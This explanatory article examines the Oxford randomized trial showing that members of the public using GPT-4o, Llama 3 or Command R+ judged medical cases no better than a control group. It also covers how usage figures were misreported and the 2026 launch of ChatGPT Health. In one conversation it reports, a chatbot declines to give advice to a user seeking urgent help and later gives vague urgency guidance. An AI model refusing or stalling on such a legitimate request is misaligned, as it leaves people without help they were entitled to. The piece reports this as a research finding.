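# How the Oxford study of chatbot medical advice was received in 2026, as ChatGPT Health launched

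## How many people ask chatbots about their health

In polls, about a third of American adults say they use chatbots for health information. In January 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that hundreds of millions of people ask the chatbot health questions every week, and opened a waitlist for ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for such questions. The next month, a team at the University of Oxford published a randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* on whether chatbots help members of the public judge medical situations. Participants who used a chatbot decided no better than those who used any other source they liked.

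A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. GPT-5, one of the models OpenAI has used in ChatGPT, is an example. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and where. A sprained ankle can usually wait until morning, while sudden weakness on one side of the body calls for an ambulance. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to book an appointment next week. Over-triage is advice that is too urgent, such as sending someone with an ordinary cold to the emergency department. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) points out that under-triage may delay necessary care, and that over-triage adds avoidable patients to emergency departments, where crowding is associated with delays and worse outcomes.

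Researchers often test this kind of advice on vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients ("a 45-year-old has had a fever and a stiff neck since yesterday"). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for scoring models, usually with no human user involved. For one benchmark, CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from medical dialogues and consultations, and ran 11 models on some of them.

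### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published four figures in January 2026, and they do not all measure the same thing. Three are in its report about American users, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which Axios covered on 5 January in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sends a prompt about healthcare each week, which Gizmodo calculated as roughly 200 million people in *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice*. More than 40 million people ask about healthcare every day. The fourth figure, released on 7 January with the announcement of ChatGPT Health, is that more than 230 million people around the world ask health and wellness questions each week. Goldman (2026) took it from the company's blog post for *OpenAI launches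 ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*.

The 5% figure is a share of messages, while the others are numbers of people. The 230 million figure is most likely higher than the 200 million because it covers a wider category, "wellness", which includes diet and exercise. The daily and weekly figures are reasonably consistent. If 200 million people ask in a week and 40 million ask on any one day, the average person who asks does so on between one and two days a week.

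All four figures come from OpenAI's own analysis of de-identified conversations. Its report does not define "healthcare", and outsiders cannot repeat the count. The company also has a stake in the subject, since it uses the same report to urge the US Food and Drug Administration to set out a clear regulatory path for consumer AI medical devices.

Not all of the 230 million are doing what the Oxford participants did. The figure includes people who want to compare insurance plans and people who want a blood test explained in plain words. Scientific American, reporting the figure, listed meal planning, nutrition advice and lab results among the things OpenAI expected ChatGPT Health to personalize. OpenAI's report discusses insurance at length, but insurance can't account for much of the total, at 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week against a worldwide volume that the company puts in the billions.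 How much is about symptoms is harder to say. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved someone assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition. Counting people instead of conversations gives a higher number. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey in which 58% of recent users had asked an AI tool about physical symptoms, and 59% about nutrition or exercise.

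Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides one outside check on real conversations, using ChatGPT histories that a panel of Americans agreed to share. Health and medicine was the main subject of 10.2% of 3.4 million conversations between July 2025 and June 2026, the largest share of any of 28 subjects, and 49% of the 65,689 adults had at least one conversation that touched on it. The 10.2% share is about twice OpenAI's 5%, though Rutgers counted conversations rather than messages, looked at only one country, and relied on volunteers. A second Rutgers report included emotional support and found a share of 22%. The share evidently depends a lot on what counts as health, but neither report suggests that OpenAI defined it broadly.

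### How the figures changed in the retelling

OpenAI's January report is about how Americans use ChatGPT, but its headline numbers are global, and some outlets mistook them for US figures. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports that 40 million Americans consult the chatbot daily. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey* also places the 40 million "in the U.S." A US total that high is unlikely. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, found in May that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly. By a rough calculation, that is under 80 million people for all chatbots together, and about half of them would have to ask ChatGPT every day to reach 40 million.

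Madhyamam's *Over 40 million users have asked ChatGPT healthcare questions* dropped the word "daily", so the number reads as a running total. The 40 million were using ordinary ChatGPT, not ChatGPT Health. Axios published the daily figure two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, and Goldman reported that the new product opened with only a waitlist for a small group of early users.

The most common error with the 230 million figure was to report it as the number of questions rather than people. DesignRush's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Health as Weekly Wellness Queries Hit 230M* makes this error in its headline but correctly refers to people in the text. The error understates the traffic, since OpenAI says people send billions of healthcare messages a week.

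The newest weekly headcount dates from July 2026, when OpenAI announced a US rollout in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) that OpenAI now puts the number at more than 300 million people a week. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI推ChatGPT健康功能 全美用戶開放*, repeated the earlier mistake of reporting people as queries, giving the figure as 300 million health queries. The rise from 230 million to 300 million in half a year is large, but it may be due as much to ChatGPT's overall growth as to any change in what people ask.

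In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reported a second figure of 40 million, which measures something different from the first. OpenAI estimated that users in the United States sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about healthcare for someone else.

### What independent surveys found

Polls avoid the problem of a company counting its own customers, but they rely on what people remember and admit to. In the United States, KFF (2026) asked in February and March about use over the past year, and in May about monthly use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that offered respondents eight specific reasons for using chatbots. The main British source is King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026),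 for which the polling firm Focaldata did the fieldwork. Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025) covers an earlier survey by Semble, a startup that sells a private healthcare platform.

| Survey | Dates | Sample | What respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Raynes and Maese | 27 Oct–22 Dec 2025 | Over 5,500 US adults | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
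| KFF | 24 Feb–2 Mar 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Asked AI about physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 US adults | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew, in Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| King's College London | 24–30 Mar 2026 | 2,093 UK adults | Used a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a GP or other NHS service | 25% |
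| King's College London | 24–30 Mar 2026 | 2,093 UK adults | Used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or other NHS service | 15% |
| Semble, in Digital Health | Aug 2025 | 2,000 UK patients | Use AI and social media for health guidance | 24% |

The American results are between a quarter and a third, despite differences in wording. The share of adults who told KFF that they use AI for health every month rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. Chatbots have not replaced older sources, though. In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had asked a health professional in the past year and 68% had used a search engine.

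OpenAI reported in January that three in five American adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months, roughly double the share that independent pollsters found over a longer period. Axios described the research behind the report as including a survey of ChatGPT users, and if OpenAI's figure came from that group, we would expect it to be higher.

The British numbers are harder to interpret. King's College London asked its question only of people who had already said they used chatbots, and let them choose several answers, so one can't add the 15% to the 25%. The 866 people who then answered its questions for those using chatbots for health, including mental health support, make up about two in five of the sample. The 15% became the headline, and Digital Health's *One in seven use AI chatbots instead of seeing a doctor* (2026) then reported that one in seven adults "prefer"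 chatbots to seeing their doctor. King's had not asked about preference, and the 15% would include someone who once asked ChatGPT about a rash because the surgery was shut.

Other British polls found much lower figures. One for Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, found that 9% of men and 7% of women in England use chatbots for health advice, according to The Independent's *Many seek health advice from AI chatbots and social media* (2025). YouGov asked a much narrower question and found that 8% of UK adults turn to AI tools first. Semble's 24% counts AI and social media together. The King's figures may be somewhat high because its sample came from an online panel in which 72% had used a chatbot.

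### Why people ask

Users most often cite speed and convenience as reasons for asking chatbots about their health. Of the American users in KFF's March poll, 65% said wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up in private. In Britain, where King's asked users for their top three reasons, 46% chose convenience and 45% curiosity. An Associated Press story that PBS (2026) carried describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who consults ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor when she has a question about a symptom from her weight-loss injections.

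Cost is a smaller reason overall, but it matters more to people with low incomes. In the KFF poll, 19% of users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, as did 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. In the Gallup survey, 32% of adults in households earning less than $24,000 had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. Yet Kikuchi and colleagues classed 48% of upper-income adults as chatbot health users, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so inability to pay can't explain most of this use.

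Waiting for care is also a factor. Among KFF's users, 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among those under 30. A quarter of the British users said they were waiting too long for the National Health Service (NHS). *AI- CA Views* (Pennell, 2026), a summary of patient feedback to Healthwatch during 2025, lists waits for general practitioners (GPs), difficulty with the NHS 111 advice line, and delays in physiotherapy.

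OpenAI reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm local time. Conversations spread evenly around the clock would give much the same result, because clinic hours make up less than two-fifths of the week if weekends are included and just over a quarter if they are not. The Rutgers data are better evidence because they compare health with other subjects at the same hour. Health accounts for about one in eight conversations around 5 and 6 in the morning, compared with one in ten overall. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, but it did not say whether people there ask more often than people elsewhere.

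Some people consult chatbots because they are unsure whether to see anyone at all, which is the reason closest to the Oxford trial. In Pew's survey, 15% of American adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and in KFF's March poll 16% had done so in the past year. Among the British users, 39% had been unsure whether their concern was serious enough for a GP. Of Pew's users, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful, but a person who stays at home on a chatbot's advice may not learn for some time whether it was good. Among the British users, 21% said they had decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response, and 14% of Gallup's recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days. King's College London notes that some of these complaints will have been too minor to need a doctor, and that without clinical oversight there is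 no way to know which.

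## The Oxford trial and its first reception, 2025

Doctors wrote ten medical cases and agreed on the answers, and the Oxford researchers then checked how often members of the public reached those answers with and without a chatbot. The patients were invented, so the researchers could tell whether a decision to stay at home was right. Polls can't show this, because pollsters never learn what was wrong with the people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice. The team released the results in April 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted online before a journal has reviewed it, and the trial later appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

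### How the trial worked

The researchers selected 1,298 online participants to match the demographics of the UK's adult population. Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes the trial as the largest user study of LLMs for helping the public make medical decisions. Most participants had no medical training, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

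The ten cases ranged from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke caused by bleeding into the space around the brain. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Not a real doctor*, also lists pneumonia, gallstones and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to Healthcare Digital's *Oxford University*, doctors drafted the cases and other clinicians then supplied the diagnoses. VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, an account of the preprint from June 2025, reports that the physicians agreed unanimously on the conditions and the right course of action. Each case included details of the person's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant.

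The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+. According to VentureBeat, the team picked GPT-4o for its popularity, Llama 3 because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Command R+ because it can search the web while answering. Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message and could send as many as they liked.

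The fourth group, the control group, could use any source they chose. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* quotes their instructions, which were to make decisions "as though they had encountered it at home". Most typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) also mentions the NHS website and people's own experience as sources.

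Everyone then answered two questions: what condition might explain the symptoms, and where should the person seek help? Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the trial's lead medical practitioner, sets them out in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Five answers to the second question appear in accounts of the trial: self-care, a GP, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance. If that was the full list, a random guess would be right one time in five.

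Reports disagree about how many cases each participant worked through. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, every participant did all ten, while Dudley-Nicholson reports that each did one. The real number was probably about two. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,800 conversations between participants and chatbots, and if the four groups were of similar size, roughly 970 people produced them.

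Random assignment matters because people who choose chatbots differ from people who don't. The Pew Research Center's survey, for example, found that Americans with higher incomes are more likely to use chatbots for health. If the Oxford team had compared people who preferred ChatGPT with people who preferred Google, any difference in scores might have come from income, age or education. With around 300 people in each group, random assignment spreads those traits fairly evenly, so a large difference in scores most likely comes from the source people used.

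The team also preregistered the trial, recording its plan before collecting the data. Such a plan normally states what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. This trial's three chatbots, ten cases and two questions allowed many comparisons, and researchers without a plan can easily end up reporting whichever one looks most striking.

### How people scored with and without a chatbot

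The researchers also gave the ten cases to the three models with no member of the public in between. The table's figures for each model come from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, and the control group's score on the second question comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
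|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a chatbot | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | about 43% |

The figures for chatbot users are upper limits, which none of the three chatbot groups exceeded.

Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming the condition, and about the same at choosing what to do. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that the difference in naming was statistically meaningful. The researchers' own summaries often merge the two results. The press release says chatbot users did not make "better decisions" than the control group, which is true of both questions but omits that they did worse on one. The project's web page, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the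 general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), overstates the harm by saying people are "better off not using chatbots", which is true for naming the condition but not for choosing what to do. The clearest wording is in a commentary for GPs, *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which reports the two results separately.

VentureBeat also reported that the control group was "76% more likely" to identify the right conditions, which overstates the gap. The control group's 47% is about 36% higher than the chatbot users' 34.5%. The 76% is most likely a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The control group's odds were 47 to 53, or 0.89. Odds of 0.50 for the chatbot users, equivalent to a score of about 33.5%, would give that ratio.

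The second question matters more for safety. Someone with a clot in the lungs who calls an ambulance doesn't need to know the name of the condition. On this question, chatbot users did neither measurably better nor worse than people using an ordinary search, and more than half of the answers in every group were wrong. Payne and colleagues report that both chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate how serious the cases were. TechCrunch's *People struggle to get useful health advice from chatbots, study finds* (2025) had made the stronger claim that chatbots increased this tendency. The authors' later commentary claims only that using a chatbot did not reliably correct it.

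The models' own scores on the second question, which action to take, were also fairly poor. Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions and the worst at choosing an action. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at Mass General Brigham, told the New York Times that this is probably because models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, with much less exposure to the judgement that doctors learn through experience. A participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly in more than two cases out of five. Poor communication can therefore explain most of the fall from 95% to below 35% in naming conditions, but much less of the failure to choose the right action.

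Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the comparison with models "alone" was somewhat misleading, since people with experience of LLMs had probably written those prompts. Her objection is reasonable and fits the study's interpretation fairly well, because a model has an easier job with a complete, well-organized case than with two lines from a worried person.

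### Where the conversations went wrong

In the press release, Bean and colleagues say that users often did not know what to tell the chatbot, that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that replies often mixed good information with bad.

The conversations show roughly where correct diagnoses were lost. According to heise online, the models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 94.9% when they had the full case. This drop of 22 to 30 percentage points occurred because the models had only what participants chose to type. At least another 30 points were lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The two losses are similar in size, so neither the participants' descriptions nor their use of the replies can explain the whole result.

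One of the gallstones conversations shows how the first kind of loss happened. The participant told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" that could cause vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway meal. Command R+ suggested indigestion, which the participant gave as the answer. VentureBeat lists the location, severity and frequency of the pain as missing, although the message called it severe. The location was probably the most useful detail, since gallstones typically cause pain in the upper right of the abdomen, and a doctor would have asked about it.

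The New York Times reported that about half of the mistakes appeared to be user error. Reuters and Scimex both reported that the researchers examined about 30 conversations in detail. The estimate probably rests on that small sample, in which case "half" means around 15.

Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper that users should not have to craft the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Amelung and colleagues, who include several of the trial's authors, later looked at how often the chatbots had done this. For each model in two of the ten cases, they picked the longest conversation that ended in the right action and the longest that ended in the wrong one, twelve in all. Two raters scored the conversations with a method designed for assessing medical school applicants, without knowing which model they were reading or how the participant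 had done. The models did worst on "structuring", which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3 earned a positive mark for it. Twelve unusually long conversations can't represent all 1,800, though a chatbot would presumably have more chances to ask questions in a long conversation than in a short one.

In one of the twelve, a user with months of stomach pain, who had vomited twice in the past week, asked whether they needed to be seen that day. Participants in the trial had to answer almost the same question. The chatbot replied that it couldn't find any relevant information. When the user asked again, it described how doctors diagnose cyclic vomiting syndrome but still gave no information about urgency.

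The mixing of good and bad information probably accounts for much of the second loss. The Decoder reports that the models suggested 2.2 possible conditions per conversation on average, while participants put about 1.33 in their final answers, of which only about a third were correct. If one of the 2.2 suggestions was right and participants picked 1.33 of them at random, they would include the right one about 60% of the time. Participants actually gave a correct condition about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. The comparison is rough, because some participants will have written down conditions that the chatbot never suggested, but it gives no sign that people could tell the good suggestions from the bad. Payne's explanation in the Gavi article is that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when writing their answer.

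In another conversation from Amelung and colleagues, the user was playing a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted and short of breath. The user first asked for urgent medical help, and the chatbot declined to give medical advice. When the user described the symptoms, it brought up angina and heart attack. After the user mentioned nearly fainting and looking pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, and did not mention the heart again. Anaemia, one of the ten conditions in the trial, is probably the right answer here, but it was third in the list. When the user asked whether the situation was urgent, the chatbot recommended "prompt medical advice" from her usual healthcare provider or an urgent care clinic.

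### Two answers to the same brain bleed

Reporters most often used the example of a 20-year-old engineering student who gets a crippling headache while out with friends one evening. It hurts him to look down. He also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, all of which VentureBeat describes as red herrings. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage and needs to go to hospital immediately.

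The New York Times printed what two participants wrote to GPT-4o about this case. One described a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache, and advised resting in a dark, quiet room, taking over-the-counter painkillers, and seeing a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other participant had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck, trouble concentrating and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o named meningitis and brain haemorrhage as possible causes and told the user to go to the emergency room or call the emergency services.

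Reuters presents these as the same symptoms with one adjective changed, and Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences." But the second participant also said that the headache came on suddenly, which the first had left out. Lumley, a professor of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, points out in the blog post *Medical chatbots* (2026) that sudden onset and a stiff neck are both signs of a very serious event. The example therefore illustrates missing information at least as much as sensitivity to wording.

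GPT-4o's first answer was still bad. The message mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are enough to make a doctor worry about meningitis, and one question about how quickly the headache had started would have revealed the missing fact. Lumley compares this to how statisticians, lawyers and plumbers have to learn what to ask people outside their field.

It is hard to know how much of the difference, if any, came from the wording. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Measuring the effect of "suddenly" would require sending both messages many times and comparing how often each led to advice to go to the emergency room. Mahdi told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes had such a large effect. The project's web page gives one other example, in which the models' answers changed dramatically when users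 mentioned returning from Saudi Arabia.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

All three models had done well on MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exam questions. The researchers compared the models' scores on those questions with how participants did when using the same models. The models' exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, according to heise online, and participants sometimes scored below 20% where the model alone had scored above 80%.

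An exam question leaves out the hardest part of the participants' task, which is deciding which facts matter and putting them in order. The question's writer has already done this, so the model only has to recognize the pattern. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a clearly stated medical problem the "preformulation gap". One of their test cases opens with a patient who is throwing up and thinks it may be food poisoning. An exam question would probably mention the patient's diabetes in the first sentence, but this patient reveals it only later, along with having skipped their insulin, which makes a life-threatening complication possible.

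Doctors close this gap by asking the patient questions, which is called taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors had already reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and taking the history. A test that supplies the history in advance can't show whether a model can obtain one.

Developers often test chatbots in conversation with simulated patients because recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive. The Oxford team tried this too, instructing a separate LLM to play the patient, using everyday language and short messages, without drawing on medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. VentureBeat reports that these simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A developer relying on that figure would have overestimated how well real people do by at least 26 percentage points.

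The difference probably arises because real participants left things out and forgot what they had read, whereas an LLM simulating a participant, even one told to write simply, is likely to pass on most of the case and take in all of a long reply. More realistic simulations may narrow the difference. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a system for testing medical triage chatbots with simulated users based on real conversations from services in Kenya, South Africa and India. Its developers found that such tests reduce the number of failures that reach real users but do not eliminate them, so they still recommend monitoring the chatbots after launch.

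### Limits of the trial

The participants were imagining symptoms described in written cases. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation group at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about made-up cases than about their own health. Real patients might do better or worse. A person with actual stomach pain knows where it hurts, can answer questions that the written case doesn't cover, and has more reason to read the reply carefully. But the participants had a tidy description to copy from, and Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told VentureBeat that someone in blinding pain wouldn't write very good prompts. The control group was imagining its symptoms too, so the use of made-up cases affects the comparison between the groups less than it affects the scores themselves.

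The trial also used only ten cases. A different ten could have given noticeably different averages, particularly on the second question, where the result depends on how many of the cases are emergencies. The averages do not estimate how often people make mistakes in daily life, where colds are far more common than brain haemorrhages.

Everyone in the trial took part online. One of the funders was Prolific, a company that supplies researchers with paid online participants. If this trial's participants came from its panel, they may have been more comfortable with computers than the average adult, and some may have hurried. Matching the sample to the population's demographics doesn't rule out either possibility.

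The Decoder notes that the researchers connected participants to the models through programming interfaces rather than ChatGPT itself, and gave the models none of the standing instructions that companies add to their own products. Such instructions can, for example, tell a model to ask users questions first, so the same models might have done somewhat better in their makers' apps.

The trial also had no group that consulted a doctor, so it couldn't measure how far chatbot users or people with a search engine fell short of a GP or a nurse on the phone. The researchers can conclude only that chatbot users did no better than the search engine group. Payne warned in the press release that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". That is fair, since most users chose the wrong action, but by the same measure searching the web was about as dangerous.

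The models tested were state of the art in late 2024, but OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with models it describes as significantly better at health questions.

### How people received the preprint

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, the preprint, reported the same main figures that the journal published ten months later. TechCrunch covered it on 5 May 2025, within weeks of its release. Mahdi told the site that the study had revealed "a two-way communication breakdown", and recommended that people rely on trusted sources for health decisions. He also argued that developers should test chatbots in the real world before releasing them, as drug companies do with new medicines. TechCrunch contrasted this with the plans of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft to use AI in health, and noted that the American Medical Association advised doctors against using chatbots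 for help with clinical decisions.

VentureBeat, writing for businesses in June, focused more on what the trial implied about testing. It warned that a customer service chatbot could answer every prepared question correctly and still fail with real customers, who are vague or annoyed. The results did not surprise Volkheimer. They reminded her of the early days of internet search, when people also had to learn how to phrase a query. She thought the emphasis should be on how people interact with the technology rather than on the machine. She also warned companies against blaming their users, noting that front-line clinicians learn to ask questions in a certain way, with some repetition, because patients leave things out or lie from embarrassment.

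The Decoder called people the "bottleneck" in its headline and attributed the poor results to the way humans and machines interact, not to the models themselves. This is too generous to the models, which chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases when tested without users. Of the early reports, The Decoder's was the most careful about the trial's limits. It noted that the researchers had not tested reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and mentioned a recent paper in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, had outperformed humans at diagnosing difficult cases. The objection that the trial tested the wrong models therefore dates from well before the journal published the trial.

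The magazine of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body and trade union, covered the preprint in July. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) accurately reported the finding that people using chatbots had a lower chance of getting the right diagnosis than people who googled their symptoms or asked friends. Payne told Blackburn that she had been surprised at how badly the chatbots did with patients. She compared medical exams to a driving theory test, which doesn't show that someone is safe on the road. Her main argument was that policymakers' hopes did not match what the technology could do, and she said that AI would not make up for a shortage of healthcare workers. Blackburn added that doctors would need to be aware that patients might arrive with inaccurate information from a chatbot or turn up at the wrong service.

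That same week, Microsoft had announced a system that it described as a path to "medical superintelligence". The company said the system solved more than eight in ten difficult case studies, while practising doctors solved two in ten. Blackburn put the two results side by side. Both could easily be true, because Microsoft's system was working on case studies, and the models in the Oxford trial had also done very well at naming conditions when they received the whole case.

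The authors' message hardly changed between the preprint and the journal article. The university's February 2026 press release repeated word for word the statement Bean had given the BMA's magazine in July, and Payne used the driving test comparison again in her March commentary for GPs.

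## ChatGPT Health opens to a limited group, January 2026

On 7 January 2026, eight months after the first news stories about the Oxford preprint, OpenAI announced a section of ChatGPT reserved for health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes how it works. Users open Health from the sidebar, and if they ask a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT suggests moving there. The main new feature is that users can link their own data. In the United States, the company b.well collects lab results, visit summaries and clinical history from a user's healthcare providers. iPhone owners can link Apple Health, which records movement, sleep and activity. Other connections include MyFitnessPal for diet, Function for lab tests and Instacart, which turns a meal plan into a shopping list. ChatGPT can then consult this data to answer questions such as how a user's cholesterol is trending.

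OpenAI said it would store health chats, files and linked data apart from the rest of ChatGPT, with extra encryption, and would not train its foundation models on the conversations. ChatGPT may bring a fact from an ordinary chat into Health, such as a recent house move, but it does not bring anything from Health into ordinary chats.

OpenAI opened a waitlist for ChatGPT Health and at first let in only a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributes the exclusion to local regulations that require additional compliance measures. OpenAI confirmed to Pye, in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026), that it would not offer the product in the UK or the EU until it had worked through those requirements. People in Britain, where the Oxford team recruited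 its participants, could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions. OpenAI expected to open Health to everyone else "in the coming weeks", but Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) found that it still had a waitlist in mid-March, and the US rollout did not come until July.

### The company's case

OpenAI argued that huge numbers of people were already asking ChatGPT about their health, so it should give them a more private place to do it and better information to work from. It also said that people's health records are usually scattered across patient portals, apps, wearable devices and PDFs. With those records in one place, ChatGPT could explain test results, help someone prepare for an appointment, suggest changes to diet or exercise, and compare insurance plans.

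Linked records could plausibly fix part of the problem in the Oxford trial, where participants often left out facts the chatbot needed. A record can supply a patient's age, diagnoses and medicines, but not current symptoms. The student with the brain haemorrhage would still have had to mention that his headache came on suddenly.

Goldman recounts an example that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave reporters from her own life. Simo was in hospital with an infection after a kidney stone, and a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. ChatGPT, which had her medical history, warned that the drug could reactivate a serious infection from years before. Simo told the doctor, who was relieved and said she had only a few minutes per patient on her rounds.

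Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, defended such tools in The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, saying "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it." For someone deciding whether to seek care, the alternative is more often a search engine. Most of the Oxford control group used one, and the group did no worse than the chatbot users. Wachter's point is stronger for lab results and old records, which the trial did not cover. Anil Dash, a technology writer quoted by Axios, thought giving medical information to a chatbot was a bad idea but conceded that its answers are far easier to understand than most medical jargon.

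### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Much of the likely use comes close to both, since many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms and whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's picture of the Health screen shows a prompt asking how the user is feeling. The company also said that its physicians had shaped how urgently the model encourages people to follow up with a clinician, which is a form of triage. Simo's story is about a treatment decision, although she took ChatGPT's warning to a doctor, as OpenAI wants users to do.

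Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried ChatGPT Health in January and described the results in a column that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). He linked ten years of data from his watch and asked for a simple score for his heart health and longevity. ChatGPT gave him an F. After he added his medical records, it gave him a D, and when he repeated the question several times, the grade ranged from F to B. His doctor considered his risk of a heart attack very low. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that this estimate can run low by an average of 13%. ChatGPT also repeatedly failed to retain his age and gender. OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the swings in his grade and that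 it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release.

There is no agreed way to give a heart a letter grade, so the F alone doesn't prove much. But giving the same person grades from F to B is a fault whatever the right grade is. ChatGPT did refuse to estimate when Fowler would die. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts his account with that of Amy Gleason, a US health official who had found the product accurate and whose daughter has a rare disease. Neither case is much evidence of how often ChatGPT Health is right, and neither was about how urgently someone needed care.

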